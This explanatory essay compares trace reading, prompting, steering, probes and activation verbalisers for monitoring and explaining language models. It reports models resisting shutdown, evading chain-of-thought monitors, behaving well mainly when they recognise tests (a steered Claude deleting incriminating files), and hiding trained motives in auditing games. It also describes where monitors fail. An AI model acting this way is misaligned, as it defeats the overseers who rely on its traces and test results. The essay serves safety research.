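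Changing a scenario can also change a rate for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour of interest. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, which produced a median drop of 47% in signs that Claude models knew they were being tested. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that this was probably because some models hadn't noticed the opportunities for misconduct, which the researchers had buried among mundane material. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so mistaking such a change for better behaviour could easily affect a decision about a release.

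### Different causes with the same effect

Different internal causes can produce the same response to a changed prompt, which is the main objection to explaining a model from its text. Gemini may have had no preference about its own survival and been unsure which instruction took priority. It may have had a mild preference for survival that a clear instruction outweighed. Or it may have been trying to solve a puzzle that the new message solved for it. All three would lead to full compliance once the prompt ranks shutdown first. The experiment rules out a drive strong enough to override clear instructions in this setting, but Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference remains possible.

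In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader described the results differently. In this reader's view, the model had recognised that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but had not seen this as reason enough to disobey an explicit instruction. If so, similar reasoning could cause trouble wherever nobody had thought to forbid it. One of the investigators replied that the results fitted this description, provided the goal came from the user's instructions, but were not evidence of a general drive that carries over between tasks. Another reader suggested training a goal into a model instead of stating it in the prompt, to see whether the model would resist shutdown when no instructions conflicted. This would still be a black-box experiment, and it would help to distinguish explanations that the original experiment could not.

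Results from experiments on internals can also have more than one explanation. Bogdan and colleagues also studied their maths traces through the model's attention layers, and found some components that attended heavily to a few earlier sentences, often those that made plans or expressed doubt. But heavy attention to a sentence doesn't show that the sentence affects the answer, and a sentence's position in the trace confounds these results. The researchers therefore blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later ones. This puts the model in a state it would never normally be in, so the effect might be an artefact. To check, they compared the results with those from resampling, an experiment on text that doesn't have this problem. The two sets of results were positively correlated for 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

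This reply shows that both kinds of experiment have confounders, but not that they can answer the same questions. No prompt could distinguish the two models that give the same outputs but add differently, while a single well-chosen change to the activations might.

| Experiment | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how often a behaviour occurs | That the model never does it in these situations | Why it does it |
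| Changing the prompt | A cause that would produce the behaviour whatever the prompt said | Causes that respond to the change in the same way |
| Resampling until an idea is gone | That the behaviour depended on the model writing the idea down | Whether the same idea was at work in the activations |
| Transplanting part of a trace | That the transplanted text has no influence of its own | Whether the hint also affected the answer directly |
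| Changing activations | That the output doesn't depend on what was changed | What the changed part represents, and whether other parts compensated |

A researcher could test whether Gemini has a mild preference for survival by looking for a direction in its activations that represents shutdown as a threat to the model, removing it, and checking whether the model resists shutdown less when the instructions are ambiguous. But shutdown in this environment also means failing the task, so the direction might represent failure instead. The researcher would need prompts in which the model faces shutdown after finishing its task, or fails the task without facing shutdown, to tell the two apart.

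## Monitoring and explaining as different jobs

Monitoring means deciding, case by case, whether a specified condition holds, while explaining means saying why a model acts as it does. A company that uses Gemini as an agent needs to know which of today's runs include an attempt to disable a shutdown script, so that someone can step in. The company may never find out whether Gemini has a mild preference for survival, and may not need to. The same reasoning trace can be used for both monitoring and explaining, which is probably why people often discuss them together.

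The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this sort of monitoring in its cybersecurity evaluations. Models have to find a hidden string of letters and numbers by hacking a simulated system. UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model reviews and labels the reasoning and actions in each run, which requires a definition of cheating but not a theory of why models cheat.

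### A useful filter that explains nothing

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts of an agent at work, and the agent did something seriously wrong in 100 of them. A monitor catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other transcripts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

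Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms (8.3%) are correct, but staff can now find 90% of the bad transcripts by reading about 1% of the total. A flagged transcript is about 83 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random.

False alarms still take time to check. At OpenAI, staff have 30 minutes to show that a flag on certain training and evaluation runs is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. If every alarm in the example took the full half hour, checking them all would take about 545 hours. OpenAI also estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

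The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common bad transcripts are. If there were 10,000 of them, the same monitor would raise 9,900 alarms, and 9,000 (91%) would be correct.

Nobody could learn from these numbers why the agent misbehaved. Like the lie detector that nobody could explain, the monitor might depend on something that merely accompanies the misconduct. Someone who knew the cause of the misconduct could better predict when the monitor might fail. But even a good explanation may not help identify individual failures. The company can use the finding that Gemini resists shutdown when its instructions conflict to rewrite those instructions, but not to identify which of yesterday's runs went wrong.

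### Three ways to test monitorability

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses "monitorability" for the property that makes an AI system easier or harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define it as how well an observer can pick out specific features of what a model does, for example whether it will cause harm. The paper, from OpenAI, proposes three kinds of test:

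- An intervention test changes something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint. Researchers run each question with and without the change to establish its effect, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the response.
- A process test asks whether the trace reveals the steps needed to solve the task.
- An outcome-property test asks whether the monitor can detect some property of the model's final response, such as whether it cheated on a coding task that has no honest solution.

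*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of these evaluations, and in each the monitor receives the trace and the task context but not the final answer.

The basic score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it leaves alone. The monitor in the example above would score 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. A monitor that flagged everything, or nothing, would score zero. The score would be the same whether 100 or 10,000 of the transcripts were bad. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but a company can't use it alone to predict how much staff time false alarms will take.

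Outcome-property tests are plainly monitoring, while process tests require something close to an explanation. For 47 × 36, the necessary steps might be to work out 47 × 6 and 47 × 30 and add the results. Researchers decide which steps are necessary by studying the task, not the model, so finding those steps in the trace doesn't establish how the model got its answer, though it may seem to. A model could recall the product and write out the steps anyway, as Hong and colleagues' probes indicated for some multiplications, and its trace would still pass.

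Intervention tests involve causes more directly. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores how far monitors flag that traces "reveal the reasons behind the final responses". For a hint that helps the model succeed, the score is

score = min( *E*[*Z* | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1] / *R*, 1 ),

where *X* = 1 means the hint was present, *Y* = 1 means the model succeeded, and *Z* = 1 means the monitor attributed the success to the hint. *R* is the smallest share of the successes that must be due to the hint.

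Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 with it. At least 60 of the 80 successes are then due to the hint, so *R* is 60/80 = 0.75. If the monitor attributes 45 of the 80 to the hint, the score is 0.5625 / 0.75 = 0.75. Dividing by *R* makes sense because the model would have got some answers right without the hint, and we shouldn't expect the traces for those answers to credit it. But the formula can't show whether the monitor picked the right runs, so a monitor that attributed all 80 successes to the hint would get the maximum score of 1.

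A monitor that does well on an intervention test for the right reasons has identified a cause of the model's answer. But the researchers chose and inserted that cause, so the monitor only has to recognise it. By contrast, Google DeepMind's team had to come up with the idea that conflicting instructions made Gemini resist shutdown before they could test it. Monitoring can include questions about causes, provided someone has already specified which cause to look for.

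### Whether a reader could reach the same answer

Monitorability demands less than faithfulness. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes testing whether models acknowledge the cues that influenced them from testing whether a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the trace. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons and colleagues focus on monitorability because nobody can measure faithfulness directly. That would require fully interpreting a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning, which nobody can do.

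They therefore pair legibility with coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the model's output. Coverage is also scored from 0, for a trace with none of the necessary steps, to 4, for a complete mathematical proof. The two scores are independent, so a complete proof in a language the user didn't write in could score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

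Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring. To check it, the researchers removed more and more of the derivation from a good solution to a chemistry problem, and the coverage scores fell as expected. This was a weak check because they had refined the scoring prompt on these same examples, but the scores also fell when they damaged a larger and more varied set of traces.

Emmons and colleagues then scored five reasoning models on hard benchmarks, counting only questions that the models answered correctly. Average legibility ranged from 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95% to 99%. Some lapses were serious, such as when OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B gave final answers that its reasoning never mentioned.

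A trace with full coverage explains how a person could reach the answer, which may not be how the model reached it. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would have received full marks as a trace. Emmons and colleagues exclude such easy tasks for this reason. They make an odd exception for multiple-choice questions, where a trace in which the model reports guessing at random gets full marks for accurately reflecting its lack of reasoning. This assumes the trace is faithful, although the measure is meant to avoid the need to establish that. They do recommend checking that such guesses are rare.

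### Evidence from either side of the old boundary

Monitoring need not be limited to text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) notes that developers may achieve monitorability by looking at actions or activations, although OpenAI too has so far relied on traces. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its "actions, outputs, and other available evidence". The definition doesn't name activations but clearly allows for them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), calls an agent monitorable insofar as someone can catch it misbehaving.

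By these definitions, a language model that reads traces, a program that checks an agent's commands and a probe on the agent's activations can all do the same job, and a company can choose among them by accuracy and cost. Monitorability therefore covers both white-box and black-box methods. In Google DeepMind's table, monitoring belongs in the column for work with aims other than understanding, whichever row its evidence comes from.

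The usual vocabulary makes it easy to miss the difference between monitoring and explaining. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes trace monitoring as a way to stop treating advanced AI as an "impenetrable 'black box'", though reading traces is itself a black-box method. In March 2026, OpenAI called its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", as though the two went together. They often do, but a trace that reads "Let's hack" is easy to flag and reveals very little about why the model decided to hack.

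Developers use traces for both monitoring and explaining. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card (the safety document published with a model) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the card, the main value of monitoring for misalignment is greater visibility into misbehaviour, plus an extra layer of protection. The card adds that traces have been important to how OpenAI understands its models' misalignment, which is an explanatory use.

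*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* separates monitoring from explaining. It proposes that developers publish four indicators, two on the quality of traces, including their faithfulness, and two on how well monitoring works. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published all four.

### How well monitors can use traces now

Early results were encouraging. Guan and colleagues found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that monitors did better when they saw reasoning traces than when they saw only actions. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's performance and be more monitorable, though it used more computing power in total. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning traces from its replies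 also helped.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in trace monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. When the monitor had the full context, Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

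OpenAI's *Safety Overview* says that models of this class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to try. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A model can evidently become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time. The better behaviour is reassuring only insofar as the evidence for it doesn't depend on monitoring. The trend has since continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

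One UK AISI simulation suggests that a trace can make a monitor worse. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. The system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so it would be unwise to generalise. UK AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and miss rates alone don't show whether the trace reduced false alarms. Perhaps the monitor missed more violations because it accepted the trace's plausible explanations for actions it should have flagged.

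Test results may not carry over to ordinary use either. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI looked for causes of the decline in a November study. According to Inc. Russia, it covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study used two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Models could do more without a trace after some changes of architecture and when they had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better after their initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over the trace. OpenAI calls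 these measures "imperfect proxies" but takes them together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

The first measure supports that forecast better than the second. If a model can do more of its reasoning in its activations, it has less need to write that reasoning down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that this ability grows as perplexity falls. Redwood Research wants independent evaluators to verify reports of a related quantity, opaque serial depth, for models near the frontier. But developers will also give better models harder tasks, some of which may still need a long trace.

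The evidence on how models' control over their traces affects monitoring is mixed. Inc. Russia reports that models with more control weren't more successful at evading monitors in separate tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that, across 12 models, the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the test.

UK AISI has more direct evidence because its pre-release testing tracks the properties that make models monitorable. Taylor and colleagues report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

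Traces could become much less useful for monitoring and still help with explanation. A monitor has to work on nearly every transcript, including those where the model wrote nothing incriminating. An investigator who wants to know why a model misbehaved can choose the few traces that seem informative and test the resulting hypotheses by changing the prompt. Traces would become less useful to her only if the reasoning she cared about also stopped appearing in the text. Both she and the people running the monitor would then have reason to examine the model's activations.

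## Internals used without explanation, and internals translated into text

Steering and probes can be useful even if nobody learns how the model works. Researchers can also have another language model describe activations in words, but then they have a second piece of fluent text to check.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Safety tests lose much of their value if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. Apollo Research, an outside tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

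Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure this effect. Researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never did, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

To see what the model would do with less of this suspicion, the researchers steered it. They built some of their steering directions from pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt stated that the assistant was an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and its partner stated that the assistant was an AI having a conversation. The researchers recorded the activations on the last token of each prompt and took the difference:

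*v* = *h*(testing) − *h*(conversation).

While the model worked through a scenario, they subtracted a multiple of *v* from its activations at every token:

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the testing prompt gives (3, 5, 1) and the conversation prompt gives (3, 1, 2), then *v* is (0, 4, −1). With *α* = 0.5, subtracting *αv* changes an activation of (2, 6, 0) to (2, 4, 0.5). The first number stays the same because it was the same for both prompts. The researchers chose *α* by trial and error, since a small value has no visible effect and a large one makes the model write nonsense.

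They tried 14 directions, four from pairs of prompts and ten from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Subtracting any of them made the model write less often about being tested. Subtracting some of them also led to misconduct, usually in 5% of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8–9%. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With the testing direction subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

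The steering might have caused the misconduct only because any strong disturbance makes a model behave worse. To check, Anthropic subtracted ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones, and the model still never misbehaved. This comparison is fair for the chosen features but less fair for the directions built from prompts, because the researchers didn't adjust those directions to a common length.

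Google DeepMind's team warns that subtracting a direction might also disturb concepts related to misbehaviour. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that its directions mix test awareness with ethics, because the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't appear to represent ethics, but it can't rule it out. Another experiment is slight evidence against such mixing, because subtracting the directions produced no misconduct in scenarios about financial crime, where the model had mentioned a test only 10% of the time.

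The 8–9% is the highest result from 14 directions on one set of invented scenarios, and steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, so this is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The figure is below the roughly 11% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored without steering. Still, the result suggests that the original 0% depended partly on the model recognising the test.

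Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't understand the mechanism, and suggests that test awareness might remind the model of its ethical principles. The conclusion doesn't require knowing the mechanism, but it does depend on what the directions represent. If they represent ethics, the experiment shows only that a model made less ethical behaves less ethically.

### Why an alarm can work without an explanation

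Engineers who build an alarm from a probe need even less explanation. They train weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for activations *h* from bad transcripts and low for the rest, then choose a threshold above which the alarm goes off. Like the lie detector that nobody could explain, such a probe can be useful whether it has picked up a cause or an effect of the misconduct.

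Anthropic ran into this ambiguity when it used four of its features as simple classifiers. Across 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, the features were modestly more active when the model wrote about being tested. But the measurement included activations from the response itself, so the features might have reflected what the model had already written. That wouldn't matter for an alarm, but it would make the result useless for explaining why the model had mentioned a test. When the researchers used only activations from the prompts, the features still distinguished the two groups of responses, but less well.

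Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Yet subtracting one of them, "Fake or suspicious content", had increased several kinds of bad behaviour in Anthropic's automated audits. Changing a feature can therefore have a large effect on behaviour even if the feature is a poor predictor of misconduct.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

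In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a way to turn activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted the autoencoder, a system that learns to compress something and then rebuild it. In their version, the compressed form is a written description. Training repeats four steps:

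1. The model under study, which stays fixed, reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, about two-thirds of the way up the stack of layers.
2. A copy of the model, called the activation verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in a standard prompt. It writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
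4. The training software measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original and adjusts both copies to reduce the error.

The error *L* is the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / *L*₀,

where *L*₀ is the error from guessing the average activation every time. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

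The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because its target is a known list of numbers. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for smaller reconstruction errors. This reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable because the verbaliser first learned to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers got these summaries by showing Opus 4.5 a piece of text and asking what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stopped. They acknowledge that this builds in unknown biases.

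The two copies might have developed a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, much as others have paraphrased reasoning traces. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it apparently relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot. At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, with the new line usually ending in "mouse" or "house".

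Adding "mouse" to the description might have just made the model more likely to write that word. A different experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

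### Test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down

Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without writing that it did. In one run of the blackmail scenario, the model declined to blackmail the engineer who planned to replace it, and its reasoning didn't mention a test. But one of the verbaliser's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

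For a more systematic count, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model check the 50 descriptions for references to being evaluated. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one description contained such a reference. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never mentioned a test in its own text.

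Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives some of the rates, which were 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. The researchers also found signs of test awareness in 2 of 50 transcripts from their colleagues' everyday use of Claude Code, but both conversations were about designing evaluations.

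No one can check these results directly, because no one knows what the model represented as true. Instead, the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect test awareness. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise. The descriptions evidently vary with something related to test awareness.

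The percentages are harder to interpret. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, the chance of at least one mention in 50 would be 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or about 26%. So the figure for SWE-bench Verified could arise even if fewer than one description in a hundred mentioned a test. One of the descriptions that counted was "Consistent with swebench task format". This suggests that the model recognised a familiar kind of problem, which is weaker than suspecting that someone is testing its conduct.

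The method also misses some test awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, the verbaliser found it less often than the model wrote about it. Even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does in it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

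### Putting questions to activations

An activation oracle lets a researcher ask a specific question, whereas with a natural language autoencoder she has to read whatever the verbaliser produces. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input along with a question in English, such as whether the text is positive. In about a million training examples, the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words just before or after the activations. The researchers knew the right answers from the text that had produced the activations.

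They then tested whether an oracle could recover information that was not in the text. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, including each person's favourite food and sport. They gave a model only a sentence stating one person's name, and asked the oracle about one of the other facts. Oracles for three open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% before training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles evidently extracted some knowledge from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong. The oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

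The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, and its answer contained a made-up rationale about making a brand name memorable. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by 10% up or down. This is one reason they give more weight to unprompted descriptions. If a verbaliser's output mentions Russian when nobody asked about languages, the mention can't have come from the wording of a question.

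Tests of these methods can also be misleading. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, which anyone with the transcript could do. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model could do well on a common test without access to the target's internals, and that descriptions often reflected the verbaliser's own knowledge of the world.

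Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made oracles less vague and less prone to invention, partly by training them on questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning. The improved oracles still invent things frequently, but asking repeatedly helps. On a task of finding a secret word, 46.6% of the answers were right. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases had such an answer. They also concede that in many settings, reading the reasoning trace could give the same insight.

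### Training a model to predict experiments on itself

Another approach, first published in November 2025, trains models on the results of experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "Hint: A" and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change. In a separate task, they replaced some of the model's activations and trained a copy to predict the effect.

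| Model predicting the experiments on Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The figures are the share of predictions that were exactly right. Li and colleagues take them as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But the necessary access may not be unique to that model. When they had models describe the features of Llama 3.1, the closely related Llama 3 did about as well as Llama 3.1. They suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are.

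The same training method works with both experiments, although the hint experiment changes only text and the other changes activations. The method also has a clearer standard of truth than the other two, because anyone who doubts a prediction can run the experiment. Predictions about experiments unlike any in the training data remain in doubt. Li and colleagues write that people should always validate such self-descriptions with more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

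### The faithfulness problem in a different text

Karvonen and colleagues describe their oracles as offering "black-box interpretability", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black-box method, although both methods require access to a model's internals. The researchers use the term because the system reading the activations is itself opaque, since nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence. A verbaliser might also infer something that isn't in the activation and describe it as if it were.

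An investigator who wants to know why Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer can read its reasoning trace or the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations, but both are fluent English that may be wrong. The model learns to write by imitating people, and the verbaliser by imitating summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewards a trace for leading to the right answer and a description for helping to rebuild an activation. Neither reward depends directly on whether the sentences are true.

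Verbalisers sometimes write false sentences. Given a passage on Korean history, one named a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. These errors are easy to catch by checking the passage. Someone who finds many of them has good reason to worry that verbalisers also make errors about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to catch.

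Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They also look for independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers then looked for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The descriptions suggested a hypothesis that other evidence confirmed, much as traces suggested why Gemini avoided shutdown and researchers tested the idea by changing the prompt.

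The main advantage of a verbaliser is that its evidence is harder for the model under study to tailor to a reader. That model writes its own trace, and training can affect what it includes. A verbaliser is a separate system that works from the model's activations, which were not written for a reader. A suspicion that the model leaves out of its trace may still be present in its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser might report honestly on a deceptive model because it is rewarded for describing the activation fully, but this is speculation.

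The verbaliser isn't fully independent either, because it starts as a copy of the model it describes. In an auditing game where verbalisers helped uncover a hidden motive, the verbaliser was copied from the model trained to have that motive. Its text could therefore have come partly from knowledge in its own weights, not only from the activation it was given.

A trace has an advantage over a verbaliser's description because it can be part of how the model reaches its answer, while the description plays no part unless someone feeds an edited version back into the model. Descriptions also take up to about 500 tokens for each token examined, so describing every token of a 10,000-token trace could take 5 million. Investigators therefore have to choose which parts to examine, and the obvious way to choose is to read the trace.

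## What happens when both kinds of method are given the same task

Google DeepMind's team wants to judge both kinds of method by what they achieve on a task. This is possible in auditing games, where researchers train a hidden property into a model and so know the correct answer. They can then directly compare the results of an experiment on activations with those of a well-chosen prompt.

The contests published in 2025 and 2026 produced rankings, but the order often changed when researchers trained the model differently or when there was a change in who could search its training data.

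### One hidden motive, investigated three times

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these games, using a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, it was trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were not, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, an investigator had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in the scoring, not just notice a behavior such as adding chocolate to recipes.

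*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the objective. Google DeepMind's team cautions that some solutions amounted to searching for suspicious training documents, and doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal.

Later experiments on the same model support that caveat. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers gave the game to an AI agent that could talk to the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents succeeded only when their sparse autoencoder had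 been trained on the model's training data, and failed when it had been trained on text that left out the Oxford documents. Although the autoencoder reads activations, it may have helped mainly by giving the agents another way to find the incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that advantage. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original game. Anthropic reports that with the natural language autoencoder and no access to training data, the investigator found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the natural language autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate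 in recipes, but not for exploiting reward models, and it didn't reliably help in any condition.

This is the clearest win for a white-box method in any of these comparisons, but the researchers benefited from knowing the answer. They read activations just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from natural language autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An investigator who didn't know the motive would have had to try several layers without knowing which one to believe. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals. The change was fair because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favours the method they were testing.

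The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so some of its answer may have come from its own weights. Running it on activations from an ordinary Haiku would show how much of the answer did.

When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, they did well with search alone, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Agents that could also search later training data did worse. They expected misalignment to come from the later stages and mostly searched there, so the natural language autoencoder could help again. Searching training data fits neither row of Google DeepMind's table, because it uses neither the model's internals nor its outputs. It also works only if the data contains documents that caused the misalignment.

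### A white-box win that disappeared

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that hid facts instead of motives. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Another model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what it said. A third set answered questions as though the user were a woman, or a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of the technique being tested.

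When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the best techniques were prefilling and a related technique in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation. Both led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though guessing would get the gender right half the time. White-box techniques also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so in many runs its activations may not contain it.

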